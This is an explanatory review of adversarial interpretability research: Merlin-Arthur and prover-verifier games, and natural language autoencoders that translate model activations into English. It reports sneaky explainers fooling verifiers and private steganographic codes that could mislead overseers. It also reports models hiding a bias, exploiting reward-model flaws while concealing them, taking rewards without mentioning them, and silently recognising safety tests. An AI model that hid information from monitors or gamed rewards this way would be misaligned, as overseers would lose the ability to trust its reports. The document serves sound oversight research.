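Here x and y are inputs, c gives an input's class and M(y) is Merlin's selection from y. The selection's precision is the share of all inputs containing the selected features that belong to the same class as y. It doesn't depend on why Merlin chose those features. If half of all reviews that begin with "The" are negative, the selection "The" has a precision of 50%, however well the pair's code works.

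Let ε_c be the completeness error, which is how often Arthur fails with Merlin's selection, and ε_s the soundness error, which is how often Morgana fools him, each for whichever class is worse. The paper's main theorem is

$$\Pr(M)\;\ge\;1-\epsilon_c-\frac{r}{1-\epsilon_c+r/B},\qquad r=\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s}{\alpha}$$

B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. The other two quantities, α and κ, describe how strong Morgana is and how features combine in the data. A second formula converts precision into information. The selected features share at least H(c) − H_b(Pr(M)) bits with the class, where H(c) is the uncertainty about the class and H_b(p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p.

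For the first-word/last-word code, ε_c is 0 and ε_s is 1. With B, α and κ all equal to 1, the guaranteed precision is 50%, no better than guessing. The table gives the guarantee for smaller errors, with equal classes and α = 1.

| Both errors | κ = 1 | κ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% precision, 0.28 bits | 50% precision, 0 bits |
| 1% | 98% precision, 0.86 bits | 93% precision, 0.64 bits |

Chang and colleagues' proof for class-wise rationalization assumed independent words and players that respond optimally. This theorem makes neither assumption, but its guarantee depends heavily on κ and α.

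### Fish, fruit and a weak adversary

The quantity κ is called asymmetric feature correlation. Wäldchen and colleagues explain it with two classes of seven pictures each. In the first class, six pictures each show a different fish, and the seventh shows six different fruits. In the second class, six pictures each show a different one of those fruits, and the seventh shows all six fish.

Each fish appears once in each class, so it has a precision of 50%. But Merlin can send a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, which works for six of the seven pictures in each class. Morgana can exploit this strategy only in the two crowded pictures, so both errors are 1/7. Here κ is 6. Without κ, the formula would wrongly guarantee a precision of 71%.

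The example depends partly on how one counts features. Six of the seven pictures with any fish belong to the first class, so a person might reasonably accept "there is a fish" as evidence for that class. The same arrangement would be more troubling if the features were scattered pixels that shared only the code. Wäldchen and colleagues show that the arrangement would also defeat the three-player game, which trains a third model on the words left out.

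Nobody can calculate κ for complex data. The paper proves that κ is at most the number of possible features in one input, but that number is enormous for an image if any set of pixels counts as a feature. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that Merlin would struggle to find a set of features with a high κ even where one exists.

The other quantity, α, compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on inputs that contain features Merlin uses. If Morgana is bad at finding these features, soundness looks high only because the attack was weak. For small tables of data, Morgana can try every combination of features, such as all 3,432 ways to choose 7 of 14. For images, both selectors have to be trained networks or search methods, and the paper argues that α should be reasonably large if Morgana's method is at least as powerful as Merlin's.

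Wäldchen and colleagues checked the bound on pairs of handwritten digits, where the same small feature recurs in enough images to measure precision directly. They calculated the bound as if κ and α were small constants, and it always stayed below the measured precision. It was close to the measured precision for large selections but far below it for small ones.

The researchers also tried to make the system hide a bias. Using census records, they trained it to accept only men, with Merlin showing one feature as the explanation, and penalised Merlin for selecting "sex". When training didn't require soundness, Merlin selected "education" for men and "hours per week" for women, and Arthur continued to discriminate accurately. When training also required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to showing "sex". A larger penalty made Merlin hide it again, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the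 discrimination stopped.

This directly shows that an adversary can break a code. It worked only after the researchers removed "relationship" and "marital status" from the records. Both correlate strongly with sex, so Merlin could otherwise have used them to convey it. Morgana can undo a correlation that Merlin's choices create, but not one already in the data.

### Solutions that a small model can check

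*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the game to written solutions of school mathematics problems. The explainer was a language model from the GPT-4 family. The reader was a much smaller model, which in the main experiment was trained with about a thousandth as much computing power. It received a problem and a proposed solution, and scored how likely the solution was to be correct.

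One model played both explainers, and its prompt told it whether to be "helpful" or "sneaky". Each round had two phases.

1. A fresh copy of the reader trained on correct and incorrect solutions from the starting model and all earlier rounds.
2. The explainer trained by reinforcement learning against that reader. In the helpful role it earned a reward for solutions that were correct and convincing, and in the sneaky role for solutions that were incorrect and convincing.

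The researchers then tested whether solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. They gave 75 paid checkers 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. About half of the solutions were correct, so the checkers couldn't do well just because the model had become more accurate.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same model only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. The checkers became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model couldn't solve reliably.

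With the game, the checkers became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they checked the explainer's solutions as well as they had checked the starting model's, so the game preserved legibility but didn't improve it beyond its starting level. The explainer also solved substantially more problems than the starting model.

Training in the game made the explainer less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that, in the 2024 experiment, the explainer trained in the game solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only on correctness.

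The paper also reports that people found the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds. This evidence is much weaker because it comes from a pilot with ten checkers. They worked through the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could explain the added difficulty.

### A code in the writing style

The reader in this experiment could also learn a shortcut. Helpful solutions were mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly incorrect, so if the two roles wrote in different styles, the reader could judge correctness by style alone. Kirchner and colleagues tested for this by training a very small network to tell the roles apart. The network was almost perfect by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last round.

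The outcome seems to have depended on the details of the reward. The version that worked penalized any solution that the reader found less convincing than average, whether or not it suited the role. This pushed the sneaky role towards whatever the reader accepted, which would include the helpful role's style. Another version prioritized correctness or incorrectness over being convincing. The two styles then stayed easy to distinguish, and the reader did not become consistently harder to fool. A dishonest explainer therefore removes a code only if training rewards it enough for copying the honest one.

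The reader's size also affected the results. Training was unstable with a reader ten times smaller than in the main experiment, and it produced filler such as "Let us introduce some useful notations". When the reader was as large as the explainer, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow, and the reader did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky explainer can more easily predict the mistakes of a reader that resembles it, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

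### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could turn the solution into something easy to check. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for correctness and froze it. A translator then rewrote its solutions, either faithfully or, in the sneaky role, to support a wrong answer. The reader learned to tell correct from incorrect results.

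| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. But Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, and report only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. In their ordinary game, the explainer had to write its proof without reasoning first, which they acknowledge may have caused much of its poor result.

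"Faithful" here means only that the translator reaches the solver's answer, so the translator could replace the solver's reasoning with a neater argument that the solver never used. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation has to support a wrong answer, so the training reward penalises the translator for being more convincing than average.

*SPC* (2025) uses a similar contest, but without a helpful explainer, because its aim is to train a critic for individual steps of reasoning. A sneaky model rewrites one step of a solution to include a subtle error, and the critic tries to catch it. The winner scores 1 and the loser scores −1.

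### Retrieved documents and named concepts

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Merlin-Arthur game to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Merlin masks parts of a document to make the correct answer more likely, and Morgana masks parts to provoke a wrong one. Arthur, the language model, learns to answer correctly when Merlin has masked the document, and either to answer correctly or to decline when Morgana has.

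In tests of three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on three sets of questions, wrong answers with Morgana's documents fell by 25 to 60 percentage points compared with the original models, and by 2 to 50 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on unaltered documents. The models learned to decline to answer without any examples that people had marked as unanswerable.

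The guarantees are less secure than these results. Deiseroth and colleagues report that the selected text provably carries at least 0.3 of the information in the model's answers. But they count only questions that the model answers correctly, and their version of the bound leaves out κ and α. Their Morgana also scores each word or sentence separately before choosing which to mask, so it could miss a misleading combination.

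*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) plays the game with named concepts instead of pixels. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the pixel version had soundness of 96.3% but completeness of only 15.3%. A reader can achieve high soundness by declining to answer, so neither figure means much alone. With 32 concepts per image, completeness rose to 83.3% and soundness to almost 100%.

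Turan and colleagues say that κ and α can't in general be estimated from data, and they treat the theorem as motivation rather than something their experiments measure. They tested the method on artificial scenes in which the training images contained a misleading clue, such as grey cubes that appeared mainly in one class. When every training image had the clue, accuracy fell by 5.2 points on images without it, compared with 3.7 points for a similar concept model trained without the game. When 1% of the training images lacked the clue, accuracy fell by 2.3 points with the game and 4.3 points without it. The game therefore seems to help a model use clean examples, but the training data must already contain some.

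### What soundness leaves open

All these methods test the reader only against the adversaries that the researchers trained. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, generalise the game to several protocols, some with more than one prover, and test them on a graph problem and on checking computer code. In a 2025 talk on this work, Hammond and Adam-Day say the desirable equilibria are hard to reach because they depend on the worst case. Wäldchen and colleagues propose that an outside auditor could use their own Morgana to test a company's hiring system, but the test would be reliable only if the auditor had about as much computing power as the company.

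Training also needs questions with known answers, because someone has to decide which explainer is arguing for a false claim. School mathematics problems have known answers, but many questions people would want an AI system to explain do not. Kirchner and colleagues add that some correct judgements, such as recognising a face, are hard to justify in words.

Even a complete and sound explanation may not describe how the explainer reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues make this distinction when they say that legibility lets a person check whether a solution is correct, regardless of how the model found it. Zheng and colleagues' explainer, which lists the three most positive or most negative words after a black-box classifier has decided, could do well on both completeness and soundness. A dishonest explainer would struggle to find three strongly positive words in a harsh review, so the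 list would be evidence for the verdict, but it could still omit whatever determined the classifier's decision.

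## Natural language autoencoders and their tests for hidden codes

The adversarial games need questions with known answers, and nobody has these for the internal states of a large language model. In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method that trains an explainer and a reader together to describe these states in English. Anthropic applies the method to its Claude language models and uses it to look for misbehaviour before releasing a model. A private code between the explainer and the reader could therefore mislead the people who decide whether a model is safe.

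### From an activation to text and back

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called an activation. The activation holds some of what the model has computed so far, such as the topic of the text or a likely next word, but a person can't read it directly.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) starts from copies of the model under study.

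- The target model stays frozen and supplies the activations.
- The explainer, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the activation verbalizer, receives one activation in the place where it would normally receive a token. It then writes four or five short passages about it.
- The reader, or activation reconstructor, receives only those passages and tries to rebuild the activation. It has the same layers as the target model up to the one that produced the activation.

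In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to continue a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written the second, the explainer's text described a playful verse about an animal and suggested endings with "rabbit". The model's second line did end with "rabbit".

Write h for the activation and z for the text. Both models minimise the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one, averaged over many activations and over the texts that the explainer might write:

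$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{explainer}(h)}\big[\|h-\text{reader}(z)\|^2\big]$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reader that outputs the average regardless of the text has an FVE of 0, and one that reconstructs every activation exactly has an FVE of 1. If outputting the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reader's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

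One training step goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of activations from the target model. The explainer writes several texts for each one.
2. The reader rebuilds an activation from each text. Its update is ordinary regression, a single gradient step that reduces the squared error.
3. The explainer earns a higher reward for texts with a smaller error, and reinforcement learning makes such texts more probable.

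The explainer samples its words, as Lei and colleagues' explainer did, so it needs reinforcement learning. Each training step updates the explainer as if the reader were fixed, but the reader also changes at every step, so over thousands of steps each adapts to the other.

### An objective that doesn't ask for English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires the text "to be human-readable, or even to bear any semantic relation" to what the activation contains. They describe two ways the pair could do well on this objective without explaining anything.

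The first is steganography, the hiding of a message in something else. The explainer could write strings of tokens that mean nothing to a person but that the reader has learned to turn back into activations. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token text can carry up to about 8,300 bits, which leaves plenty of room for such a code.

The incentive to develop a code is also stronger than in most of the earlier cases. One bit is enough to encode a positive-or-negative label, and encoding more doesn't reduce the pair's error. An activation contains thousands of numbers, so any extra detail the text can carry lowers the error a little further.

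The explainer could also copy out the original input. The reader shares its early layers with the target model, so it could process the copied text and produce nearly the same activation. The explanations sometimes quote the input word for word, but they have fewer than 500 tokens and the training activations come from longer texts, so the explainer can't copy everything.

Some early runs went wrong in the first way. The text became garbled while the FVE kept rising, which directly shows that the score measures communication between the two models rather than whether a person can follow the text.

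### What keeps the text readable

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues responded to the garbled runs by adding a warm start, which is a round of ordinary supervised training before the joint training. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The explainer learned to produce this list from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reader learned to produce the activation from the list.

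Claude's list for a history of Korea that broke off in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty" mentioned the unfinished title, the formal style of a chronicle and the account of a cabinet meeting that should follow. Claude saw only the text, not the activation, so its lists are guesses about what a model might represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the lists introduce unknown biases.

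The warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training raises it to 0.6 to 0.8, with each doubling of the number of steps adding roughly the same amount. The explanations keep the style of Claude's lists, short paragraphs with topic headings, through the end of training.

The second safeguard is a penalty for drifting. With it, the explainer's update maximises

$$-\log\|h-\text{reader}(z)\|\;-\;\beta\,D_{KL}\big(\text{explainer}\,\|\,\text{warm-started explainer}\big)$$

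on average. The second term grows as the explainer's word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start, and β sets how much this matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the penalty keeps the explanations fluent. A similar penalty in Lazaridou and colleagues' caption game slowed language drift but did not stop it.

The protection is partial here too, as writing quality declined steadily during training. In informal experiments, dropping the logarithm from the reward gave better writing at the same FVE, but training took longer.

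Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, conclude more broadly that a text can contain enough information to distinguish one activation from others and still describe it wrongly, and that the reader needs only the distinguishing information. They attribute the output's fluent English to the warm start and the penalty, and argue that neither is a reason to believe the output.

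### Shuffling, paraphrasing and translating the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the pair had developed a code by altering the finished explanations and measuring how far the FVE fell. A paraphrase should work almost as well as the original if the reader relies on what the text means, but it should destroy the signal if the reader relies on the exact words or their order.

| Change to the explanation | What it disrupts | Loss of FVE |
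|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the points | Codes in the order of the points | Small |
| Paraphrase | Codes in the choice of words | Small |
| Translate into French | Codes in English wording or spelling | Small |
| Rewrite to remove contradictions | Wording, and some of the claims | Substantial |
| Summarise in two or three sentences | Wording, and most of the detail | Substantial |

The losses from the first three changes did not grow over training. They should have grown if the pair had gradually been building up a code. The French result is especially useful because a code in particular English words would be unlikely to survive translation, so the reader must have got most of its information from the meaning.

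The last two changes are harder to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that both remove information, so a loss is expected and isn't clear evidence of a code. That argument is reasonable for the summaries.

The reason is less obvious for the contradictions. An explainer that can't determine whether a passage is a poem or a joke might include both claims, which together would accurately convey the uncertainty. But a contradictory claim could also be a signal largely unrelated to its meaning, and removing it would produce the same loss. The gap for these two changes may also have widened late in training, when a code would be most likely to appear.

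Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that there is "little evidence of steganography" in their NLAs. They think training would likely degenerate into steganography eventually if the optimisation pressure were high enough, though they haven't observed this in their runs with the warm start. They also list a subtler possible limitation of the method, which is that the text may be "only seemingly interpretable".

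### A code that survives translation

Changing an explanation's wording can reveal a code only if the code depends on the wording. Suppose the explainer names one of eight Korean kings whenever a text is about Korean history, and the explainer and reader have come to use the choice of king to signal how formal the text is. The sentence "The text mentions King Jungjong" is fluent but false. A paraphrase or French translation keeps the king's name, so the reader still gets the three bits encoded in the choice of king, and the FVE hardly changes.

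The code is like "punk" for "child" in the translation game. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves in general that consistently relabelling what the texts mean leaves every reconstruction score unchanged if the reader undoes the relabelling. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) defines a private code as false wording that the reconstruction depends on and that only the jointly trained reader can decode.

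The penalty for drifting would do little to discourage such a code. If the warm-started explainer was equally likely to name any of the eight kings, always naming the one that fits the code adds log 8 ≈ 2.1 to the penalty, before multiplying by the weight β. A single nonsense token that the warm-started explainer would write once in a million tries adds about 13.8. The penalty therefore pushes the explainer away from nonsense and towards codes made of normal-looking sentences.

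Small codes could also go unnoticed because the test measures an average. Paraphrasing did cause a small drop in FVE, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't say what information was lost. Some of it is surely ordinary nuance. But the one fact an overseer cares about, such as whether the model intends to deceive, might account for very little of the variance in an activation. Encoding that fact would barely improve the score, so training gives the pair little reason to encode it in particular, and a high FVE doesn't guarantee that the explainer has reported it.

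### How often the claims are false

An explainer could build a code from the false claims in its explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 explainer on ordinary texts and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each explanation into claims and check them against the text. The checker made some mistakes, but it is clear that many of the claims were false.

| Type of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
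|---|---|---|
| Theme | The content concerns records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named entity | The text mentions a figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | An alleged quotation | 24% |

About three-quarters of the specific details were wrong, but most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, the explainer named a particular Korean chronicle that did not appear in the text, which was about Korean historical records.

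The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during joint training, while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the flat rate as a sign that the training doesn't directly encourage false claims. The training doesn't discourage them either, so a rising FVE is not evidence that individual claims are becoming more accurate.

The explanations did become more informative in other ways. Scores improved with training for all three Claude models the researchers studied, on five tests where they knew something the activation should contain. Some gains were modest, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test with Opus 4.6.

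To test whether the reader depends on the false claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured the change in reconstruction error. Deleting a true claim raised the error more on average than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both differences were noisy, and the researchers call the reader only a weak check on individual claims.

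A private code isn't needed to explain the result for related false claims. Any educated person would still infer from the name of the wrong Korean king that the text is about Korean history. But deleting a claim can't distinguish this case from one in which the choice of king is a private signal, because the error rises in both. An independent reader could help separate the two, since it would understand only the public association.

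Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes instead of relying on single claims. They give more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens, because such claims were true more often. They could establish this only for claims about the input text. We don't know whether the same holds for claims about what the model is thinking, since nobody can check those against a known answer.

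### Editing the text to change the model's behaviour

The steering experiments provide better evidence that the words have their usual meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation from the carrot rhyme. They ran the original and edited texts through the reader and subtracted one rebuilt activation from the other. They then scaled this difference and added it to the target model's real activation at the end of the first line.

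When the intervention was strong enough, the target model stopped ending its rhyme with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on the older Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

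Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", the intervention might have just made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for a random odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the explanations did.

The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these explanations, computed the difference as before, and added it at a single token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they added a random vector. The edit contained no instruction to answer with an odd number, so the model apparently used the information that even numbers were penalised.

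If the pair had been using "reward" as a code for something unrelated, there would have been no reason to expect this edit to work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues go further and take the result as evidence that the explanation captures the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading, in which the added numbers carry the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt with the same content. The state would then influence the choice, but it could be a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs rather than a belief.

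The experiment also tests the reader more than the explainer. The reader began as a copy of a model that knows English, so it could turn "penalty" into a suitable activation even if the explainer often made false statements. The experiment tests only the words that the researchers edited, and they describe the set-up as brittle. Small changes to the prompt altered the target model's behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public service.

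### Use in audits

Another test is whether outsiders can use the explanations. In one case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations described the user as a Russian speaker well before the reply began, and before any obvious cue in the prompt. The researchers suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

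Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that a model recognised a safety test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the explanations contained such signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding, although the model never voiced any suspicion. The explanations also contained them on 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations.

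The measure also changed as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic or pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond in the same way. Some cases were also missed in a test where the model could blackmail an engineer. The method flagged fewer runs than the model's own written reasoning did, apparently because the researchers sampled only fifty tokens from each long response.

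The most demanding test was an auditing game in which an AI agent had to discover the motive behind a model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Researchers had trained the model, a version of Haiku 3.5, to exploit the supposed flaws of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The flaws came from a fictional Oxford study. The agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA but no access to the training data, and less than 3% of the time without the NLA, even with other interpretability tools.

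These rates are low, but the auditing agent was a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had not trained with the explainer, so its success must have come from the ordinary meaning of the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) notes that Anthropic has continued to use the method, including in the audit of Claude Opus 4.8.

It is less certain that the useful text described the activations. The explainer in the auditing game began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its parameters already contained information about the fictional study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list this among the method's general risks, since an explainer that is a full language model can infer things that the activation doesn't contain. If an activation represented only chocolate in a recipe, the explainer could have added the motive from information in its own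 parameters. The auditor would still have won the game, because the explanation gave the model's motive correctly even though it misdescribed the activation.

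## Outside audits of natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and several trained pairs for open language models, so other researchers could test the method. Most of the tests published since then check whether the individual claims in an explanation are true, and whether the reader depends on them being true.

### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto audited the released pair for Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters. The test replaces one claim in an explanation with a contrary one, for example a marathon in Boston with a marathon in Chicago, and leaves the other words alone. The reader then rebuilds the activation from both versions. If z is the original explanation and z′ is the version with claim c flipped, the test measures

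$$\Delta(c)=r(z)-r(z')$$

where r is the similarity between the real activation and the rebuilt one, scaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1. A claim is grounded if flipping it lowers the score by more than a threshold.

The explanations had an average score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of their 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

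The result depends on editing only the claim itself. Dingeto tried two models as editors, and one often rewrote the surrounding words too, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded. The published figures use the other model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

The 2% is a lower bound, because reconstruction scores respond weakly to small changes. In a related check, where the activation was known to contain a particular topic, the score picked out that topic only 28% of the time. The comparison between details and general meaning is more reliable. A linear probe, a simple predictor fitted directly to activations, was about one-third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the gist of the text. Many of the details therefore seem to be missing from the activation, or at least hard to extract, and the explainer makes them up.

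The reader can still do well because it relies on the gist. Paraphrasing the explanations preserved 89% of the score, while masking the content words left only 4%. But masking would also destroy a code made of content words, such as the choice between Korean kings, so this test can't rule one out. The flip test is more informative, because flipping false details should have lowered the score more often if they carried much of it.

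This can be reconciled with the finding of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that deleting a true claim raises the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. Deleting "a marathon in Boston" removes the information that the text is about running, while changing the city keeps it. Both results fit a reader that uses a claim's topic but makes little use of its details.

### Private codes where the truth is known

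Nobody can list everything that an activation from real text contains, so Dingeto trained small language models on stories built from a template with five slots: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Each activation came from a point between the object and the activity, so it could not contain the activity or the ending. Dingeto then trained an explainer and a reader on these activations in the usual way, with a warm start followed by joint training.

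In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The explainer wrote that she was at a market with a mirror, and the text still scored 0.94.

| Word in the explanation | Truth | Drop in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reader hardly used the only true word. It depended most on "paint", which was false and named something the activation could not contain.

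Private codes like this formed in all five training runs, three of which used the stories and two a similar template about a marketplace. In the coded slots, the share of words the reader depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reader with an independent one never trained on this explainer's texts. In the coded slots, the share of grounded words fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. The true claims stayed grounded, whereas a reader that was simply worse would have lost those too. Another independent reader, trained on sentences with different phrasing and word order, gave nearly the same results.

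Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of codes in their own pairs, and the sandbox doesn't refute this. Its warm start taught the explainer to fill all five slots, including two that the activation held no information about, so those two could carry anything else that helped the reader. An explainer that writes free text has other ways to use its limited space. But the experiment shows that a warm start on ordinary English sentences can't by itself prevent a code, and that a code can consist entirely of fluent, sensible claims.

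### Training the target model instead

Dingeto first tried two more obvious remedies. Training the target model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions removed information from the activations, because the easiest way to make an activation easier to reconstruct is to drop whatever the explanation leaves out. Rewarding the explainer in the released Qwen pair for grounded claims raised the reward, but only because the explainer merged and rearranged its sentences, and the flip test showed no improvement.

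The remedy that worked in the sandbox is RECAP, short for "readable encodings via co-trained auxiliary predictors". It changes how the target model itself is trained. Small linear predictors read the model's activations and must report chosen facts, such as whether each of 64 common words occurred recently in the text. The model and the predictors together minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta)+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}\big(h(\theta),y\big)$$

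The first term is the ordinary language-modelling loss for a model with parameters θ. The second is the loss of the predictors, with parameters φ, when they predict the facts y from the activation h. The weight w sets how much the second term counts. The facts come from the text itself, so no explainer is involved and the model can't reduce the second term by using a code in the explanations.

After this training, new explainers in the sandbox described the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes formed in five runs. The language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001.

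The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text. With RECAP, 44% of the words the explainer named were true, compared with 6% without it. But the share of grounded words still exceeded the share of true ones by 33 percentage points, down from 42. A probe was much more reliable than the explainer, scoring a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP.

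Dingeto then simulated an adversary who replaces a true word in the explanation with a false one, choosing the false word that keeps the reconstruction score as high as possible. This avoided about 87% of the drop in score that a random false word would cause. The probe still ranked true words above false ones 95% of the time, because it reads the activation and the adversary can change only the text. Without RECAP, the probe did no better than chance.

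Developers have to build RECAP into the target model's training and keep it there. When Dingeto continued training Pythia without the extra predictors, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps. The method also gave no advantage for words outside the chosen list, and it shows only what an activation contains, which may not be what the model acts on.

These limits matter because the appeal of a written explanation is that it can reveal something nobody thought to look for. RECAP requires developers to choose the facts in advance and have correct labels for them. A probe can already detect such facts, and nobody has correct labels for a hidden motive.

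### A pair that learned to write false statements

Zhang and Turner also used Qwen2.5-7B, in an experiment that Denamganaï cites as evidence that good reconstruction doesn't require true explanations. They trained one pair with the ordinary warm start on Claude's guesses, and another with a warm start on statements that Claude had deliberately written to be false but related to the text. Both pairs then went through the usual joint training.

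Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many of the explainers' claims were plausible, meaning true of the text or of the world.

| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the end of training, the two pairs reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one pair's explanations contained about ten times as many plausible claims as the other's. Joint training also made the ordinary explainer less truthful, whereas the developers had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Zhang and Turner used a much smaller model and only 20,000 training documents, so the decline may not occur in larger systems.

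They propose two explanations for the false pair's high score. The first is that a few true fragments were enough to produce it. Even when Claude tried to make every statement false, it nearly always correctly quoted the last words of the text, which strongly affect the activation at that point. A separate pair trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, which is about the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67.

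The second explanation is that the false claims formed a pattern. Claude may tend to invent one kind of false claim for recipes and another for legal texts, and the reader could learn to infer the subject from the kind of claim. This would be a private code if only the trained reader could use it.

Both explanations could be true. The final-paragraph experiment directly supports the first. The second remains untested, and replacing the reader would be a good way to test it.

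Joint training did remove some useless material. In another run, Zhang and Turner had Claude end every guess with a call for the destruction of Carthage. The explainer learned to do the same, but stopped within the first 100 of about 780 rounds of joint training. The sentence took up space and was the same for every activation, so it couldn't help the reader. A false claim that varies with the text can help, which may be why false claims survived joint training.

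### Why relabelling leaves the score unchanged

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that the explanations mean what they appear to mean. Let E be the explainer and R the reader. Let σ be any relabelling that never turns two different texts into the same one, such as swapping "reward" and "penalty" wherever they occur.

Now build a new pair. The new explainer writes what E would have written and then applies σ. The new reader first undoes σ and then does what R would have done. The full round trip is

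$$(R\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ E)=R\circ(\sigma^{-1}\circ\sigma)\circ E=R\circ E$$

The two relabellings cancel, so the new pair rebuilds exactly the same activations as the old one. Any score that depends only on the original and rebuilt activations, including FVE, is therefore the same for both pairs.

A person who reads the explanations gets a different result. When the old explainer wrote "reward", the new one writes "penalty", and the person takes the word at face value. Denamganaï writes J_M(E) for how well a monitor M, which could be a person or another model, tells true accounts from false ones by reading E's texts. A second proof shows that

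$$J_M(\sigma\circ E)=J_{M\circ\sigma}(E)$$

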